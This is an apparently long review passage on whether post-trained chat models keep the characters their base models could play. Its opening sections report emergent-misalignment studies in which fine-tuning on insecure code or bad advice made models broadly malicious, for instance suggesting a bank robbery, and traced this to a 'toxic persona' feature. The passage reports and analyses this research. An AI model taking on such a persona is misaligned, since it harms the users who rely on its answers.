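The clearest example of a character that survived post-training is a malicious one. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

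Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained only on wrong answers about cars suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's original training data and used it to compare the model before and after the fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most and steered the model with each one. Ten strongly affected misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which Marks and colleagues note is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the training text. Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o made the model malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned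 versions suppressed the misalignment.

Fine-tuning on bad advice could hardly have taught the model how villains talk, because the advice contains no villains. It more likely made a character the model already had more likely to appear. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could have the same effect. When they rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, it became broadly misaligned, even though a reward score contains far less information than a written example. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or to AntiGPT. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to restore a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. These changes are so easy to make and undo that they look more like selecting a character than learning or forgetting one.

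*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) extends the work to four openly available models. Using a substitute for the models' original training text, it traces the features to web documents about villains, domination and harmful acts. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not produce the misalignment, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers based on the same content did. The form of the text apparently matters as well as the character in it, perhaps because a question and answer, unlike a web page about a villain, is evidence about the Assistant.

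Both studies looked for existing features that had become stronger or weaker, so they couldn't detect features that the fine-tuning created. They also concern the villain, a very common type of character. A model could keep the villain and still lose most of the minor writers its base model could imitate.

### When further training blurs characters

Fine-tuning might also damage the network's ability to keep characters distinct. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested this on four chat models by having each one answer 30 questions about morality as 100 different people. They repeated every question ten times and compared the original models with versions fine-tuned on insecure code and on secure code.

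After training on insecure code, the models gave many more ratings at the ends of the scale. GPT-4o's share of such answers rose from 19% to 73%. It also rose to 48% after training on secure code, which means much of the increase did not come from harmful content. Answers also became less repeatable, with the paper's measure of stability falling by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code.

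The characters' average answers moved an average of 70% further apart, although the word "collapse" suggests that the characters became more alike. This resembles the exaggerated personalities that Xiao and colleagues found in simulated people. Two simulated people who had differed slightly on a question might now answer 0 and 5, then answer differently when asked again. The range grew by this crude measure, but the characters lost nuance and became less consistent.

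Costa and Vicente then looked inside one of the models, Qwen3-235B. They gave each version 1,000 persona descriptions and calculated the participation ratio of its activations,

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. If two directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 2. If one of the two has nine times the variance of the other, it is $10^2/82 = 1.2$. The ratio therefore measures how many directions the characters effectively use.

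Training on insecure code lowered the ratio at the network's last layer by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than training on secure code did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two fine-tuned versions differed by only half a percentage point. Shifting every character equally towards villainy would leave the ratio unchanged, so something else must have happened as well.

The evidence for lasting damage is still limited. Costa and Vicente trained each version only once, so the 7-point difference could partly be luck. Their procedure also damaged the model's ordinary answers, with training on secure code alone cutting their judged coherence from 98.8 to 45.6 out of 100. The experiment does show that more training can make characters less stable, even when the new data are harmless and scores on a test of general knowledge don't detectably fall. The formula for reinforcement learning doesn't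 account for this kind of damage, because in it characters only gain or lose weight.

### Whether more reinforcement learning will weaken the picture

Developers have been doing more reinforcement learning, so findings about current chat models may not hold for future ones. Marks and colleagues give arguments on both sides of whether the Assistant will remain a human-like character, but premise 6 is about all the other characters.

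Marks and colleagues think post-training may reuse characters that the base model has already learned, partly because it could mostly draw out abilities the model already has. They cite a study in which language models struggled to learn new encryption schemes that were rare in their original training text. Reusing a character is also an easy way to satisfy the training, because a base model can already portray people pursuing goals in many situations, and developers mostly reward behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person might show. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. They also say they did not notice their theory becoming less useful in 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They present this as an impression, and they work for a company that trains such models.

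Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any human example. Networks that began with random weights learned to play chess and Go better than any person. Marks and colleagues also cite small language models that seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. With enough reinforcement learning, a chat model might learn to pursue goals in ways that belong to no character. Marks and colleagues think this is more likely if developers train models for work that no person does, such as reading industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories directly.

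Kang and colleagues are less hopeful about the other characters, writing that virtually all post-training moves models away from a faithful mixture of people. The two Qwen3 models they tested, whose post-training included reinforcement learning for reasoning, lost the most accuracy in predicting Reddit comments. Yet on one set of chatbot conversations, they had the highest MAUVE scores of any post-trained models, at 0.85 and 0.87. Results from two models in one family aren't enough to show whether reasoning training does more damage than other kinds of post-training.

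Both groups could be right. Heavier reinforcement learning could leave the Assistant as human-like as before, because developers keep rewarding the model for behaving like a helpful person. The model could still get worse at simulating other characters, because nothing rewards it for keeping that ability.

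## How well chat models play other people, and whether size helps

Anyone who wants a language model to stand in for other people will probably describe those people to a chat model. If premise 6 is right, this should work about as well as using a base model. But Kang and colleagues found that every post-trained model they tested predicted people's text in conversations less well than its base model did. On surveys, however, large chat models clearly beat their base models.

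### Predicting a group's answers

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of multiple-choice answers from people in more than 130 countries. Some questions ask for opinions or self-descriptions, and others involve moral dilemmas, gambles, factual puzzles or ratings of jokes. A prompt tells the model that it is a group of people, such as American workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. The model then has to predict what share of the group chose each option. Its score is

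$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P, Q)}{\text{TVD}(P, U)}\right),$$

where $P$ is the group's real answers, $Q$ is the model's prediction, and $U$ is an even guess that gives every option the same share. TVD is total variation distance, the measure that Groot and colleagues used for next-word guesses.

Suppose 80% of a group would divert a runaway trolley and 20% would not. An even guess is off by 0.3. A model that predicts 65% and 35% is off by 0.15, half as much, so it scores 50. If people split evenly, the formula would divide by zero, so Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset instead.

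The best of the 45 models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, so its error was about three-fifths that of an even guess. Ten models scored below zero, meaning they did worse than an even guess. The top score is probably out of date, because the newest model in the comparison, OpenAI's o4-mini, came out in April 2025.

### Scores by size

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Base model | Chat model |
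|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 8.8 | −12.0 |
| | 7 | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| | 14 | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| | 32 | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| | 72 | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| | 70 | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| | 405 | not tested | 28.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| | 12 | 7.7 | 18.6 |
| | 27 | 5.5 | 18.3 |
| OLMo 2 | 7 | 2.6 | −21.4 |
| | 13 | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| | 32 | 15.9 | 18.3 |

Chat models improve a great deal with size, but less evenly than the log-linear trend Hu and colleagues describe, in which each doubling of size adds about the same number of points. Qwen2.5 gains 14 points between 7 and 14 billion parameters but only 7 between 14 and 72 billion.

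Base models improve much less with size. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters adds less than 5 points for Qwen2.5, and the largest Llama and Gemma base models score lower than the next size down. Rounding may explain the drop for Llama, because the researchers rounded the 70-billion-parameter base model's weights to 4 bits and the smaller model's to 8 bits. When they tested the effect of rounding on a small Llama chat model, 4 bits increased the error by 0.01, which is equivalent to about 3 points, as much as the drop.

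This is weaker evidence for premise 5 than the 85 base models of Ziems and colleagues, which all learned from the same corpus and improved steadily. In both studies, though, some kinds of ability mattered more than others. Among eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with a test of broad academic knowledge but only 0.48 with one of competition mathematics.

### Two ways to read an answer

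To get predictions from base models, Hu and colleagues ended the prompt just before the answer and used the probabilities of the letters that stood for the options. They instructed chat models to "Estimate what percentage of your group would choose each option" and used the percentages the models wrote.

They had a good reason for this, since every chat model they tested both ways scored much lower by token probabilities, often far below zero. Suppose a group splits 60 to 40 on a question. A chat model might write those percentages and score 100. But if it has to pick one answer, it might give the majority option a probability of 99%. That prediction is off by 0.39, compared with 0.1 for an even guess, so by the formula above it scores −290.

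Chat models therefore lead on SimBench only when they forecast a group's answers instead of giving one themselves. The benchmark tests chat models on this forecasting, although the prompt tells them that they are the group. A model could forecast a group's answers well without being able to imitate any of its members.

This may also partly explain why size helps chat models so much. Writing a sensible set of percentages is a skill in itself, and the smallest Qwen2.5 chat model in the table scored worse than an even guess would. Its base model, which only had to assign probabilities to letters, scored 8.8.

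### Agreement and disagreement

Post-training helped most on questions where people agreed and hurt on those where they disagreed most. Hu and colleagues compared 13 pairs of base and chat models, measuring disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers are spread evenly. On questions where nearly everyone agreed, post-training added up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement rose, reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss above that. With two options, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24.

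The correlation between entropy and gain was −0.94 across groups of questions, though averaging within groups hides most of the scatter. The researchers attribute the pattern to reinforcement learning.

The pattern is weaker evidence for base models than it seems, because an even guess also does best on divided questions. It is off by 0.26 on a 76–24 split but only 0.05 on a 55–45 split. Most base models in the table scored little better than an even guess. A base model that spread its probabilities widely because the prompt left the task unclear would also beat its chat version on divided questions, even if it had no information about the people involved.

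### Surveys and conversations

In a conversation, chat models lose the advantages they have on SimBench. Estimating what share of people would make a joke doesn't help unless the model also makes the joke at about that rate. There are far more ways to answer a Reddit comment than a multiple-choice question, so most points in a conversation resemble the survey questions on which people disagree, where post-training hurts performance.

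A Reddit thread resembles the text base models were trained on, whereas SimBench gives them an instruction addressed to "a group of individuals". Hu and colleagues estimate that post-training adds 6.5 points directly, probably because chat models follow instructions better, and subtracts 1.7 points by narrowing the range of predicted answers. Most of that gain disappears in conversation, but the loss from narrowing remains.

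So the two results are compatible. Post-training may make a model better at reporting facts about people and worse at writing as those people would. To compare base and chat models fairly, researchers could have both kinds answer questions many times as individual members of a group, then compare the tallies with the group's real answers.

### Why a simulation can fail

A chat model may play someone badly for at least three reasons. The network may never have learned the character. Post-training may have suppressed a character that the base model could play. Or the chat model may still be able to play the character, but the prompt doesn't bring it out. Only suppression that no prompt can overcome counts against premise 6. A few kinds of experiment help to tell these explanations apart:

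- Changing only the prompt. If the simulation improves, the old prompt was at least partly to blame.
- Comparing a chat model with its base, using the same prompt and the same way of reading the answer. If only the chat model fails, post-training is responsible.
- Fine-tuning briefly on data about other people or tasks. If the simulation improves quickly, the network probably had the necessary knowledge already.

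SimBench includes an experiment of the last kind. It tests Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that Hu and colleagues class as a base model, though it was fine-tuned on Psych-101, the collection of psychological experiments that Ziems and colleagues also used. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 4.1 to 14.5 and the 70-billion-parameter model's from 1.2 to 8.5. Most SimBench questions are unlike those in Psych-101, so the fine-tuning can't have taught the models most of the answers. It more likely taught them that their task was to predict people's choices. Ordinary base models therefore score low partly because the prompt doesn't make that task clear to them.

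Other failures are harder to explain. Even the best chat models often did worse than a guess that split responses evenly among the options on questions about Machiavellian attitudes, belief in conspiracies, and the funniness of jokes. The researchers suspect that post-training makes models avoid unpleasant views. That could explain the first two failures, but it is less clear why it would affect joke ratings. In a regression that included both base and chat models, joke ratings had the largest error of all 20 datasets, after allowing for how much people disagreed. Perhaps no model has learned what the people in that dataset find funny.

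Reasoning step by step before giving percentages lowered GPT-4.1's score from 34.6 to 33.1, and a reasoning budget lowered Claude's from 40.8 to 39.5. Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberate reasoning leads models to predict that people will be more rational than they are.

### Simulated personalities

SimBench tests fidelity to groups, so it gives little information about the range of characters a model can play. Xiao and colleagues had chat models fill in a personality questionnaire as fictional people. They call the loss of variety among such people persona collapse. Their coverage score, the share of real respondents with a simulated person close by, can be high even when personas have collapsed. If the simulated people all lay along one long line winding through the space of possible answers, the line could pass close to most real respondents. In the paper's illustration, such a line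 has a coverage of 0.89.

They therefore also estimate local dimensionality, the number of independent ways in which people differ from their nearest neighbours. If people lie along a line, doubling the radius of a small sphere around one person's answers doubles the number of people inside. If they lie on a flat surface, it quadruples the number, and in $d$ dimensions it multiplies the number by $2^d$.

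The estimate of $d$ was 14.4 for the real respondents, so increasing the radius by 10% takes in 3.9 times as many people. It was 7.3 for people simulated by Qwen3-4B (2.0 times as many) and 5.1 for those simulated by Qwen3-32B (1.6 times). The larger model had followed the profiles more closely but had lower coverage, and its simulated people were also less varied by this measure.

The model may have followed the profiles too literally. Each profile sets five personality traits to low, neutral or high. A model that worked out all 44 answers from those settings alone would produce at most $3^5 = 243$ kinds of people, with wide gaps between them and differences in only about five dimensions. All five models with a fidelity above 0.9 placed people with high and low traits at least 7.7 standard deviations apart. Real people rated "high" in a trait still differ from each other, and the profiles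 leave out that variation.

But the profiles aren't the only cause. When Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of the real respondents, its answers still fell into separate clusters, while the respondents' own answers spread out evenly. This comparison uses a two-dimensional map made with a method that can exaggerate clusters. Turning off the model's written reasoning left its coverage at 0.64.

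Training for role-play made the simulated populations narrower. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on literary characters reduced its coverage from 0.47 to 0.16 and also lowered its fidelity. Similar training reduced the coverage of Qwen3-32B from 0.64 to 0.56, and a related model that also went through reinforcement learning scored 0.38. Developers who reward vivid, recognisable characters may therefore get fewer ordinary ones.

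The study included no base models, so it can't show whether they have the variety that the chat models lack. The Llama model trained on literary characters chose the middle option for 84% of the personality items, yet on moral scenarios it used the whole answer scale more evenly than any other model. This suggests that the narrowness is not a fixed limit of the network, although more even answers could also mean more random ones. The real respondents were all American, while the fictional people came from many countries, so coverage measures how well a simulated world population covers a sample of Americans.

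### Longer descriptions

Longer profiles might capture what short ones leave out. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* They started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, a decision-making style, and a background. Each model played every persona and answered the same questions each time. They averaged the model's final-layer activations over its answers for each persona, then calculated the average distance between personas.

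| Model | Base: two attributes → five | Chat: two attributes → five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 → 3.2 | 7.8 → 3.6 |
| Qwen 72B | 9.1 → 6.0 | 14.4 → 5.9 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 8.2 → 5.8 | 14.2 → 6.4 |

Personas became more alike as the researchers added attributes to their descriptions. Length and wording don't explain this, because the distances between personas stayed roughly stable when they rephrased a description or expanded it from 12 tokens to over 2,000 without adding attributes.

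Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that post-training makes the problem worse, since distances shrank by 54% to 59% in chat models and by 23% to 35% in base models. But the chat models started with much larger distances and ended up about level with their base models. On the same numbers, one could say that post-training sharpened the difference between simple personas and left detailed ones about as distinct as before. (Post-training can also change the overall scale of the activations, which makes such comparisons uncertain.)

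The distances could also shrink somewhat even if a model uses every detail. Suppose a description has a fixed total influence on the activations, divided equally among independent attributes. Going from two attributes to five would then multiply the average distance by $\sqrt{2/5}$, a fall of 37%. The base models' distances fell by slightly less than this.

Detailed personas also did poorly in tests of behaviour. When predicting which marketing emails would get many clicks, simulated people with only an age and a gender were right 70% of the time, while those based on detailed customer profiles were right 59% of the time. The added detail did not help predict how an audience would behave, though any one simulated customer may have been no less lifelike.

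The researchers also checked whether demographic groups that disagree strongly in real surveys disagree in simulations. On political opinions, the correlation between real and simulated disagreement was 0.30 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model, 0.14 for the 72-billion-parameter one, and −0.26 for the 90-billion-parameter Llama. Larger models seem to do worse, but the test is harsh because it used only the pairs of groups with the most disagreement, which leaves little variation to predict. The groups also combined up to four attributes, so some may have been small, and small groups can appear to disagree by chance.

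SimBench more cleanly tests the effect of adding a single detail. When Hu and colleagues narrowed a population to one group, such as people aged 30 to 49, the scores of the five best models fell by 1.3 to 4.6 points on average. The drop was 1.2 points when they specified gender and 9.9 when they specified how religious people were. The researchers chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so the drop on typical questions is probably smaller.

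Base models showed the same contraction as chat models, so suppression by post-training can't be the whole explanation. Rewording the prompt did not remove the contraction. The remaining possibility is that models have not learned how traits combine. The small transformers that Shai and colleagues trained also missed such interactions at first.

### Simulated pools of writers

Multiple-choice answers leave little room for originality. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had people write creative metaphors in English, some with AI help and some without. They then gave three chat models each participant's background, including age, sex, education and first language, and had each model write metaphors as that person.

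The study measured variety by converting each metaphor into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating its similarity to the average of the others on the same topic. A more varied pool has a lower average similarity. Every simulated pool in the main comparison was less varied than every human pool, including the pool from people who had received ideas from an AI. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3% of the variety of people who worked without AI. The study is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

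Given a short background description, an ideal simulator would fill in the missing details differently on each run, but the chat models apparently filled them in much the same way each time. The shortness of the descriptions therefore does not explain the lack of variety.

Dong and Yakura tried two remedies. In the first, simulated non-native speakers wrote in their own languages and then translated the results into English. This lowered GPT-4o mini's average similarity from 0.70 to 0.61, so the original prompt had caused some of the similarity. But the lowest similarity, 0.53 from Claude, was still higher than the 0.46 for people who had received AI ideas.

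The other remedy was to raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If post-training had only sharpened the base model's distribution, by raising every probability to some power $k$ and rescaling, then sampling at temperature $k$ would restore it exactly. But similarity levelled off at about 0.50 as the temperature rose. Only GPT-4o mini at temperature 2.0 went lower, and about one word in seven of that output was gibberish.

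This rules out the simplest form of suppression, in which post-training merely makes a model too confident in the right set of options. Post-training may still have removed the unusual metaphors in some less uniform way, or the base models may have lacked them too. Running the base models on the same task would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Writing styles under two prompts

Of these studies, *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of the prompt and uses the most recent models. The aim was to have chat models imitate customers so that a company could test its automated support agents. Each model played eight kinds of customer, such as an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer, under two prompts. One prompt described the customer with labels and example phrases. The other set levels for eight features of style, such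 as hedging, politeness and writing in capitals, and added rules against sounding like an assistant.

The measurements did not use a judge model. Adherence is the rank correlation between the level of a feature specified in the prompt and its level in the text. A score of 1 means that ranking the customers by the feature's level in the text gives the same order as ranking them by the level specified in the prompt. Distinguishability is the chance that two conversations by the same customer are more alike than two by different customers.

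| Model | Adherence: labels → style levels | Distinguishability: labels → style levels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.24 → 0.63 | 0.57 → 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.37 → 0.52 | 0.52 → 0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 → 0.60 | 0.51 → 0.65 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.15 → 0.57 | 0.45 → 0.64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.19 → 0.43 | 0.48 → 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.42 → 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.09 → −0.07 | 0.40 → 0.43 |

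The Claude and GPT models' weak results with labels were largely due to the prompt, since the same models did much better when given explicit levels of style. More capable models were not reliably better. With the more explicit prompt, Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, outperformed Sonnet and came close to Opus.

Konnelly and colleagues also tested the style levels without the rules against sounding like an assistant. On the conversations used for this test, GPT-5 mini's adherence was 0.18 with labels, 0.49 with the levels alone, and 0.62 with both levels and rules. Most of the improvement came from the levels, but the further gain from the rules suggests that the Assistant's habits were still interfering. The largest improvements were in features that an assistant normally avoids. For instance, the OpenAI models never used abbreviations such as "lol" for the customers who should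 have used them when given labels, but did when given explicit levels. Politeness hardly changed. Post-training had evidently changed the models' defaults without removing the other styles, as premise 6 predicts.

By contrast, the Gemini and Gemma models' distinguishability scores are below 0.5. Konnelly and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but the study's design seems to make the true chance level lower. Each customer went through the same five scenarios once with each support agent. Two conversations by the same customer therefore never shared a scenario, while a fifth of the pairs by different customers did. If a shared scenario always made two conversations more alike, a model that ignored the persona would score about 0.4, which is almost exactly what Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma scored.

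Neither prompt worked, so we can't tell from the comparison whether these models lacked the styles or post-training had suppressed them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure to write longer or shorter messages on request is surprising for such a capable model. A technical fault that kept the persona from reaching the model would produce the same numbers, so someone should repeat the test before drawing conclusions about the whole family.

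Following a style sheet also doesn't show that a model resembles a person, because a sociolinguist set the levels by hand and the study did not compare the text with that of real customers of each kind. Some of the text was plainly artificial, with polite customers repeating "Thank you so much!" and hesitant ones putting "um" at the start of a sentence. The models' customers were easier to tell apart in longer conversations, and each customer had only five conversations with each agent, so small differences between models mean little.

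### Personality and reasoning

A faithful character should also think as well or as badly as the person it represents. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised or lowered each of five personality traits by changing the activity of neurons associated with that trait, rather than by prompting. They used Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and models from three other families.

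In the Qwen2.5 models, personality affected results on reasoning and arithmetic tests most at 7 billion parameters and hardly at all at 14 billion. Its effect on following instructions was strong at every size. Chen and colleagues infer that reasoning depends less on personality as models grow.

Part of this pattern has a simpler explanation. The smallest model got only 14% of the arithmetic problems right to begin with, so its score could not fall far. The largest got 90% right, so its stability is more informative, but the same change to a few neurons might also have less influence in a larger network.

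In the models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, raising any of the five traits reduced average scores on a broad set of reasoning problems, and so did lowering it. Low extraversion reduced scores by 39.5 percentage points. Because changes in both directions made the models reason worse, the intervention probably damaged the network to some extent, and the lower scores may not be an effect of personality. The difference between high and low settings is better evidence, because both involve an intervention. In 14 of 19 comparisons, that difference was in the direction expected from research on human personality. Chance alone would produce at least 14 matches about 3% of the time, or more often if the comparisons are not independent.

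If reasoning does separate from personality in larger models, it could help or hurt fidelity. Extraversion has little to do with how well people do arithmetic, so a larger model that makes a shy character as good at sums as an outgoing one is more faithful. But the separation could also leave a character who is supposed to reason badly with the model's full ability.
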